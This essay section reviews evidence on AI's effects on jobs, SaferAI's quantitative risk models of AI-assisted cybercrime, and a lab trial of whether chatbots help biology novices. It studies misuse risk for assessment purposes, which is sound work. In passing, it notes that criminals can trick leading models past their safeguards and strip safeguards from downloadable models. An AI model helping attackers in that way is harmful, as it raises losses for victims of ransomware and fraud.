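If chatbots are reducing employment, it should fall most at the firms that use them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations with high exposure scores, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

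Two years after ChatGPT's launch, researchers studying Danish workers could rule out average effects above 2 percent on earnings or hours. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Young people's employment had declined in jobs with high exposure scores, as in the United States, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming chatbots for the early decline, because it compares people in the same occupation. Interest rates or a fall in demand for accountants would affect accountants in both groups.

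However, about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to support their use, and active support almost doubled that share. The difference between workplaces therefore understates the effect of use, as in the encouragement trial for loneliness. If support raises use from 40 to 80 percent and affects pay only through use, and the effect of support is at most 2 percent, the effect of use could be as large as 5 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.4).

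Firms without chatbots might also hire less because they expect to adopt them soon, or because customers now do the work themselves with a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation and market-wide effects among the weaknesses of such comparisons. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before much of the improvement in AI agents.

### From a gap to a number of lost jobs

A task that a model speeds up may become a smaller part of someone's job or a more valuable one. To separate these cases, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Collaborative use had no significant relation to young people's employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly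 faster growth. A list of only what a model can do would not show this difference.

The 19 percent gap also doesn't give the number of jobs that AI has eliminated, because it depends on what happened in the comparison group. The two highest-scoring fifths held 57 percent of young workers in November 2022. An 11 percent fall there and a 10 percent rise elsewhere leave total employment in this age group about 2 percent lower:

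*0.57 × 0.89 + 0.43 × 1.10 = 0.98*

If all these jobs would have grown by 10 percent without AI, the age group has about 11 percent fewer jobs than it would have had (0.98 ÷ 1.10 = 0.89). But some young people who couldn't get a high-scoring job probably took another one, which would have raised employment in the comparison group. In the extreme case, AI changed which jobs young people hold without reducing how many have one. So even if AI caused the whole gap, the loss could be anywhere from zero to 11 percent.

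The loss could also be larger if AI reduced employment in both groups. Anthropic says its method would not attribute a parallel rise in unemployment among all workers to AI. AI investment can also widen the gap by creating jobs in low-scoring occupations. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have raised US construction employment by 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026).

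Goldman Sachs has published something close to a dose-response slope. In September 2026, its economists estimated that each additional 10 percentage points of exposure is associated with 0.1 points less job growth a year in the United States, Canada and France, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos que las empresas atribuyeron* (2026). A job with a score 50 points higher would grow half a point more slowly each year, or about 1.75 points over three and a half years. That is similar to the payroll data, where the highest-scoring fifth of jobs grew 2 points less than the average over three and a half years. Like the other comparisons, this slope is a correlation and leaves out effects common to all jobs.

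Goldman Sachs has also estimated the total effect. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that AI reduces US job growth by about 25,000 a month where it replaces workers and adds about 9,000 where it helps them, a net loss of 16,000 a month. These figures are inferred, not counted. Fortune (2026) explains that the true loss is probably smaller because the method doesn't fully account for data centre construction or the extra demand that lower prices create.

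### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs also counts announced layoffs for which companies cite AI as a reason. It found 208,000 in the United States from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count is a poor measure of AI's effect and could overstate or understate it.

Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Frank and colleagues call this "AI washing": executives would rather talk about new technology than about poor results or overhiring. Even an honest attribution lacks a baseline, because the company might have cut the same job a few months later for another reason. But the count of job cuts attributed to AI also leaves out jobs that companies never advertise and posts they don't refill. The payroll data suggest that most of the adjustment happens this way.

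The monthly numbers also vary too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that keeps its own count, recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

Surveys are more informative when they include a comparison group. The OECD asked more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries about changes in their workforce, according to Infobae. Of the firms that use AI, 11 percent had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of the firms that don't. Only 9 percent of the firms that used AI and cut staff said AI had played a major part. But growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which could hide some job losses caused by AI.

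Call centres are a useful test because customer service representatives rank second in Anthropic's usage-based score. Goldman Sachs puts US call centre employment 39 percent below its trend, which fits the prediction that these jobs would be among the first to decline. But the estimate depends on the assumption that earlier growth would have continued, and it doesn't separate the effect of chatbots from other possible causes, such as companies moving the work abroad.

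The harm from a lost job also depends on how long the person takes to find another. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. The survey data don't show whether AI was the reason, so the bank classified people as likely displaced by AI based partly on their occupation's exposure score. From 2025, this group took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find a new job, and was about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Slow hiring in those occupations could cause the same delay whatever the reason for the layoff. The study also can't measure the harm to graduates who were never hired.

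## AI-assisted cybercrime

Economists can check job exposure scores against employment records, but cybercrime has no equivalent records. Victims often hide attacks to protect their reputation, criminals don't publish their failures, and neither usually records whether AI helped. Anyone estimating how much harm a more capable model would add therefore has to assume values for steps between capability and harm that nobody has measured.

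In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, tried to estimate harm from capability evaluations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that use scores on two benchmarks to estimate damage in dollars per year. Each model is a chain of steps from a capability to a harm, with a number and an uncertainty range for every step. The result is in effect a dose-response curve, with a benchmark score as the dose and expert judgement in place of measurements.

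### From a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

All nine models use the same formula:

*expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success*

An attacker can be one person or a whole gang. The first two factors are separate because AI might draw new criminals in, or it might let existing ones work faster. The probability of success is itself a product:

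*probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …*

Each term also depends on the benchmark score of the AI system that the attackers use. The probability for each step has to be estimated given success at the earlier steps. Suppose the same half of all gangs can manage both the first step and the second. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives a success rate of 25 percent, but the true rate is 50 percent. An expert who considers only the gangs that passed the first step will answer 100 percent for the second, which gives the correct product of 50 percent.

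Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. *Choose scenarios.* A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. SaferAI's lists allow 560 combinations. The team cut them to nine, favouring attacks that are realistic, common in the past and likely to become easier with AI.
2. *Break each scenario into factors.* The stages of the attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. An objective counts as a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack.
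3. *Estimate the baseline.* The team estimates every factor for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics, court cases and security companies' reports.
4. *Choose indicators.* Each factor gets the benchmark whose tasks seem most relevant to it.
5. *Estimate the uplift.* Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.
6. *Combine the estimates.* A simulation turns the experts' ranges into a range for the total harm.

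A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is weak evidence that a reviewer will notice a badly wrong number, since the test involved only one reviewer and three changes.

The models assume that attackers can use the AI system as if it had no safeguards, which is maximum exposure in the two-stage method. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that criminals can still trick even the leading AI models into helping, and can modify models that anyone may download. If safeguards improve, an analyst can multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets past them.

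### A baseline for ransomware

SaferAI published its full working for one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, locks its files and demands a ransom.

The estimated number of gangs starts from about 700 "affiliates", people or groups who carry out such attacks with software from a larger criminal organisation. The team assumed that 200 of these are gangs of ten, that 40 percent of the gangs target companies of this size, and that 40 percent of those both copy and lock the data. About 29 percent of attacks begin the way the scenario specifies. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

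For the number of attempts, the team had three estimates. The gang's working hours suggested 150 a year, records of past successes suggested 350, and the income a gang needs to stay together suggested 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom, because only about 30 percent of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. Nine stages with success rates between 50 and 90 percent multiply to 6.4 percent. The total is:

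*10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year*

Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million. Published estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime are in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so this scenario covers at most about a thousandth of that cost.

The team also compared the baseline with real payments. If all of the roughly 3,000 affiliates it assumes are working earned as much as members of these ten gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The company Chainalysis counted $813 million worldwide in 2024. That is close, given how many of the inputs are guesses, but errors in the inputs can offset each other. The team estimates from past cases that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a gang of ten. The baseline's figures imply only 13 per gang (200 × 0.064). If 35 is correct,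 some other factor must be too high for the ransoms to match.

### How experts turn a solved task into a number

The team considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards to the people who reported them. It doesn't rank its tasks by difficulty, so the team had a language model rank them and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

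*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) had already tried out the central idea in a pilot study with Cybench. An expert reads the description of a task and imagines a model that solves that task and every easier one more than 90% of the time, but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates the probability that a gang with that model would succeed at a particular stage of an attack. The gang is not expected to face that exact task, so the expert has to infer what else such a model could do, which of those abilities would help at this stage, and which defences would still work.

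Each answer consists of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The ransomware scenario has ten factors that need estimates, and the team chose five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to answer 50 questions. To save time, the team didn't ask about stages that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time. After a first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then each gave a final answer.

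Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI invited took part in the workshop. Some expected AI to bring new gangs into ransomware. Others replied that the main obstacle for newcomers is getting established criminal groups to accept them and victims to take their threats seriously, rather than technical skill. Some thought gangs would attack more often once AI did the slow technical work, while others thought more attacks would draw too much police attention. The experts also disagreed about whether more victims would pay, since they couldn't tell whether a model that is good at code would also be good at negotiating.

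Some of the answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. The team also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, and was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another.

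A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the nine experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each instructed to answer as a different kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. One human expert looked through their answers for implausible values.

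Human experts and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. Probabilities left less room for disagreement, because both groups knew the baseline and a stage that already succeeds 80 percent of the time can improve by a quarter at most. Quantities have no such ceiling, and the gaps compound because the formula multiplies them. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

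That comparison doesn't show which group is right. If the humans are, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably much too low.

### Combining the ranges

The team estimated a range for the total harm using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They first fitted a curve to each expert's range for each factor, so that values near the best guess come up often and extreme ones rarely. The computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplied the values as in the formula. It did this 100,000 times for the published ransomware figures.

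Here are two such draws, with invented numbers. A draw from a relaxed expert might give 8 gangs making 180 attempts each, a 4 percent success rate and $0.6 million of damage per success, or $35 million a year. A draw from a worried expert might give 30 gangs making 400 attempts each, a 12 percent success rate and $1.2 million per success, or $1.7 billion a year. No single value differs by more than a factor of four, but the totals differ by a factor of 50. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert keeps such differences in outlook from averaging out.

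The next table compares the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario with the baseline. "Saturated" means a model that can solve nearly every task in both benchmarks.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of autumn 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running their own software there | 50% | 61% | 60% |
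| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Reaching other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other stages combined | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| All nine stages | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of the above | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

With the AI of autumn 2025, small improvements across the stages together raise the success rate by 70 percent. Combined with slightly more gangs, attempts and damage, they make the total two and a half times as large. The fall from 61 to 60 percent in the second stage makes no sense, since a more capable model can't be less useful. Murray and colleagues found several such reversals in the simulated experts' answers and almost none in the humans'.

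The bottom row simply multiplies the most likely values. The simulation gives lower figures and very wide ranges:

| | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely total is lower here because the experts were very unsure about individual stages. For running software on the victim's network, their range with current AI was 10 to 92 percent. When several ranges are that wide, most draws include at least one low value, which makes the whole product small. The occasional draw with high values throughout produces the very large totals.

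In the model, the most likely total doubles from autumn 2025 to saturation. That increase is much smaller than the uncertainty about the level, since the top of the autumn 2025 range is 200 times the bottom. The range covers only uncertainty about average yearly harm. Actual losses would also vary from year to year, and one catastrophic attack could exceed any total in the table.

### Results for all nine scenarios

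Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing average harm with and without AI. With AI at its autumn 2025 capability, average harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attackers | Crime | Harm with AI of autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Invoice fraud by deceptive email | Largest rise |
| One to three people | Theft of data for extortion | Rise |
| One to three people | Theft of passwords for resale | Rise |
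| Gang of about ten | Knocking online services offline | Rise |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against small firms | Rise |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
| Leading state-level hackers | Power cuts at a regional utility | Rise |
| Leading state-level hackers | Power cuts at a major utility | Rise |
| A leading state's top unit | Espionage against an arms maker | Fall |

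The estimates were significantly higher still with saturated benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor drove the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts was never the main factor.

The two falls are partly an artefact. The simulated experts did argue that a mediocre AI tool could slow down or mislead a highly skilled team. But they also tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges where the baseline had a long upper tail, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the team's curve has this average:

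*average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6*

A baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 61 has an average of 17. If a simulated expert answers 5, 10 and 15 for these values, the average is 10. The harm appears to fall by about 40 percent, although the most likely value is still 10.

The largest rise is also weakly supported, because it concerns deceptive emails and neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people. The simulated experts had to guess at this ability from tasks about software. They reasoned that models already write good personalised messages and gather information about victims. This is plausible, but it comes from general knowledge rather than the benchmark scores.

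Even placing a real model on the scale requires a rough approximation. The best system on BountyBench had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of them. The system had also had three tries at each flaw, while the experts were imagining a model that succeeds more than nine times in ten.

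Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities, and hope that published numbers will let critics say exactly where they disagree. Comparing stages within one scenario is reasonable, but ranking the nine scenarios is less convincing, because differences in the width of the simulated experts' ranges can turn an estimated increase into a decrease.

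### What the formula leaves out

The models hold defences constant while attackers get better tools, but companies can use the same AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. BountyBench tests whether AI models can repair flaws as well as find them, and the team used only the scores for finding them. Murray and colleagues reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders and that later versions can include defence. Faster adoption by attackers is a good reason to expect more harm at first, but it doesn't justify leaving defence out of the saturated estimates, which describe a later time when defenders would have had longer to respond.

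Critics also point out that profitable crimes attract more criminals. In the baseline, a gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. With the simulated experts' values for autumn 2025, this rises to about $5 million, yet the number of gangs grows only from 10 to 12. If the number of gangs grew in proportion to income per gang, there would be about 24, and the yearly harm would be roughly $500 million instead of $258 million. Other reactions would reduce the harm, because gangs would run out of easy targets, and victims losing that much would spend more on security or press governments to act.

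SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their formula treats these factors as independent. Statistical methods can link them, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and the researchers doubt that poorly estimated links would be better than none.

The same problem affects the stages of an attack. Estimating each stage's chance of success given success at the one before removes part of the problem, and Murray and colleagues add that tying the stages to the same benchmark scores removes some more. But the stages can still share uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small firms are equally likely to have weak or strong defences, and that each of nine stages succeeds 80 percent of the time if they are weak and 40 percent if they are strong. If an analyst treats the stages as independent and gives each one 60 percent, the attack succeeds 1 percent of the time.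 But if all nine depend on the same unknown, the attack succeeds 13 percent of the time against weak defences and almost never against strong ones, which averages 6.7 percent. Drawing a whole set of values from one expert at a time captures this shared uncertainty only where the experts differ, so it misses doubts that they all have.

Some critics would drop the chain of steps, describe the new model to experts in detail and ask them to estimate the total damage. The experts could then consider defenders, profits and anything else they thought important. SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that two people answering a broad question may have quite different scenarios in mind. They cite older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. The chain also shows defenders where AI helps attackers most.

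The critics answer that experts may agree about each step and still disagree about the total, in which case the chain only hides the disagreement. SaferAI's researchers want to try both methods and use the broad answers to correct the detailed ones. A large gap between the two would at least show that the chain leaves out something the experts consider important.

Neither method works well for crimes that don't exist yet. All nine scenarios resemble past attacks. A new kind of attack has a baseline of zero attackers, and multiplying that baseline still gives zero.

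### Comparing the predictions with losses

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues accept that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses show no effect, that is strong evidence against the model. They also expect companies that track cybercrime to see a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per gang once AI saturates BountyBench. For small firms, the simulated experts predict a much smaller rise, from 200 attempts a year to 250, which could easily go unnoticed when nobody counts failed attempts.

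AI models have improved greatly since the simulations of October 2025, so the saturated estimates probably describe late 2026 better. For ransomware against small firms, multiplying their most likely values gives nearly six times the baseline harm, if gangs have adopted the best models and defences haven't changed.

Insurance claims are one place to look for such a rise. The cyber insurer Resilience saw no losses from AI-specific attack routes in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with SaferAI's models, which predict more attacks of existing kinds, with higher success rates, because an insurer would record those attacks as ordinary ransomware or fraud. Allianz, another insurer, has likewise observed that losses involving AI are recorded under other labels.

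The one large change in Resilience's figures is that human error accounted for 85.3 percent of losses in that half-year, up from 17.7 percent in the same half of 2024. Claims would show this pattern if employees were falling for more convincing messages written by AI, and it would fit the large rise that the simulated experts predicted for deceptive email. But the share could also have risen because other losses fell or because of a few very large claims. To test the prediction, an analyst would need the amount lost to deception per insured company before and after criminals had good models.

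The insurance broker Marsh reported a rise in incidents in November 2026. Like the count of layoffs attributed to AI, this figure lacks a baseline. Insurers and brokers also have a commercial interest in the risk they describe, since they sell cover against it. Their customers aren't typical of all companies and may have better security than uninsured ones, partly because insurers can demand it.

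Losses from ransomware also vary widely for reasons other than AI. Murray and colleagues cite surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. The 2.6-fold rise is about as large as the whole effect that the simulated experts attribute to the AI of autumn 2025. Losses could stay flat because AI adds little, because better defences cancel out its effect, or because ransoms happened to fall that year. Total losses can therefore refute only predictions of a very large increase.

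More detailed data would allow a better test. Large technology companies and security firms see many failed attacks as well as successful ones, so they could check whether success rates have risen at the stages where the models predict the most uplift. Insurers could ask the investigators of a claim to record any evidence that the attacker used AI, though investigators can rarely tell from a well-written email whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

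SaferAI also hopes to publish predictions before other researchers run controlled trials of how much AI helps people with cybersecurity tasks. Such a trial would test the experts' estimates for individual stages of an attack without waiting for crime statistics. But it couldn't test their estimates of how many gangs there are or how often they attack, the estimates on which the human and simulated experts disagreed most.

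## A laboratory trial of whether chatbots help novices

Biologists have already run the kind of controlled trial that SaferAI wants for cybersecurity. By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. So developers could no longer cite low scores as evidence that their models were safe. But nobody knew whether a beginner with a chatbot would get further in a real laboratory than one without.

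### Eight weeks at the bench

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

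The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the skills someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants could try as often as they liked. The people who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous biology questions, so the trial, like SaferAI's estimates, assumed maximum exposure.

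The main measure was how many people completed all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, as did five of the 76 people without them.

| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
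| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, four or more of the nine successful people would be in the group with models about 76 percent of the time. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, although the difference for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). People with models succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

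The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task fails every step of it, so the steps aren't independent.

### What the range rules out

With only nine successes, chance could easily have changed which group did better. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have been ahead, by 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

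After seeing the results, the team combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For all three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Of 1,000 similar novices, about 66 would finish the core tasks with the internet alone. With AI access as well, the best estimate is 87, with a range from about 45 to 155.

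These results make a fivefold increase very unlikely, but the models could still have hindered people or more than doubled the number who could do the work. If harm rises in proportion to that number, doubling it would double the harm. An analyst who enters "no effect" in a harm estimate because the difference wasn't significant would discard most of what the trial measured.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a different test for safety questions, the equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance what size of effect would worry them, then check whether the data exclude it. The pooled estimate from Active Site's trial is reassuring if the limit is a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but not if it is a doubling. Statistics can't settle which limit is right, because that depends on how much harm each additional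 capable person would cause.

### Why written tests gave a larger effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in an online study. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one long computer-based task each. Overall, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 percent with models, which was above the experts' average, and 5 percent without them.

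Zhang and colleagues describe participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages, about 3.4, is fairer to compare with the 1.42 from the laboratory. That ratio relies heavily on the ten people who answered the written questions.

Both results can still be right, because the tasks differed. Online, participants only had to give a correct answer, and they could submit what the model had written. Many would have scored higher if they had, because the models did better alone than with a novice on most of the tests. In the laboratory, participants also had to carry out the steps by hand.

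Experts had written most of the online questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which details matter, so the model gets a worse question. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why benchmark scores didn't carry over. A related problem occurs even without a novice. *Five things (July 2, 2026)* describes a test by the think tank RAND in which many models correctly named the software suited to a biological task about 80 percent of the time, but were less accurate when the testers put the same question inside a realistic workflow.

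People in the laboratory also had much more time to find the right answer without AI. As an invented example, suppose a task requires finding the right method and then carrying it out. In one afternoon, 20 percent of people find the method with a search engine and 80 percent find it with a chatbot, which is four times as many. After eight weeks of trial and error, the shares are 70 and 85 percent. If one in five people who have the right method can carry it out, 14 percent succeed without the chatbot and 17 percent succeed with it, which is only about 1.2 times as many.

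Some of the trial data fit this explanation. In the DNA task, people with models first requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. In the online study, however, people without models barely improved with more time, possibly because they had no failed experiments to learn from.

One of the online tasks, a long design problem, also showed no benefit from AI. People with models scored 53 percent and people without them scored 58 percent. Every participant received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the models' advantage, since nobody had to search for it. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the participants' instructions contained a mistake and the models sometimes refused to help.

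### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people attribute the laboratory result to a lack of "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain by doing something and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. If a lack of hands-on skill were the main obstacle, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't help much.

Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells, and they take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation. But these participants, too, chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The estimated link was positive, but its uncertainty range was too wide to support much of a conclusion.

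In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and from RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which examines the failures more closely. The team read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. In that task, participants had to choose components and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer, before they did anything by hand.

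| People with models, DNA task | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Reached the choice of components | 60 |
| Originally coded as choosing correctly | 56 |
| Used a workable choice in their last attempt | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Active Site coded a choice as correct if the right components were among those a participant requested. Many people requested several sets and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people with a workable plan managed the hands-on part. They were 21 percent of those with such a plan if 56 people had one, and 41 percent if 29 did.

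Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 percent as an upper estimate. Those who chose well may also have been better at practical work, so the others might have failed at that work even with the right plan. The analysts also recorded only each person's last attempt, so someone who chose correctly, made a practical mistake and then switched to a wrong choice would count as having chosen badly.

Still, wrong advice was part of the problem. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The counts cover only participants with models, so they can't show whether the advice was worse than what the other group found by searching. The two groups completed the DNA task at almost the same rate.

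### Applying the result to newer models

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. The counts in the table give a rough range for how much this could matter. If all 60 people had used a workable choice and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task. That is 32 percent of the group instead of 16, and nearly 1.8 times the 18 percent who succeeded with the internet alone. If none of the 31 people with unworkable choices had the manual skill to finish, the number would have stayed at 12. The trial data don't show where between 12 and 25 the true number lies.

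A null result is therefore harder to apply to later models than a positive one. If the trial had found a large uplift, analysts could reasonably have treated it as a minimum for more capable models, as long as developers didn't restrict access. But the small uplift found in 2025 doesn't limit how much 2026 models could help. How much of the result still holds depends on why participants failed, which the success rates alone don't show.

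The results that depend on people should hold longer than those that depend on the model, and the 6.6 percent success rate with the internet alone will probably hold longest. Luca Righetti, another senior author, writes for METR that experts had disagreed a great deal about what novices could do without AI. Future researchers can compare new models with this baseline, but they will still need their own control groups because participants and tasks will differ.

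Researchers also disagree about how long a lack of manual skill will hold people back. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people confuse two kinds of know-how. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the organisers had expected, but very few people in either group finished the harder tasks.

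Newer models do well on parts of the work that happen at a computer. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, they matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures, with more mixed results on tasks that require creativity. Bad advice is therefore a less likely obstacle in a new trial. But SecureBio's study is still a capability evaluation, and the 2025 models also had excellent scores before novices used them.

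### Slow trials and fast releases

Righetti counted four leading models released during the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

Righetti proposes continuing to test every new model with benchmarks and running trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean for real users. If a trial finds a large effect, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. Righetti acknowledges that this doesn't work when nobody can reverse a release, for example because people have already downloaded the model, or when even a few months of higher risk would be unacceptable.

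The trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a widely used written benchmark in biology, at $2.9 million. Finding people who can run a trial is harder than paying for one, and this trial took four people more than a year. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

### Experts and attackers

Nobody has published a laboratory trial of whether AI models help trained biologists, which may be a more serious gap than the lack of a trial with newer models. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from cold war bioweapons programmes, points out that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Experts are more likely to notice, so the same model could be more useful to them.

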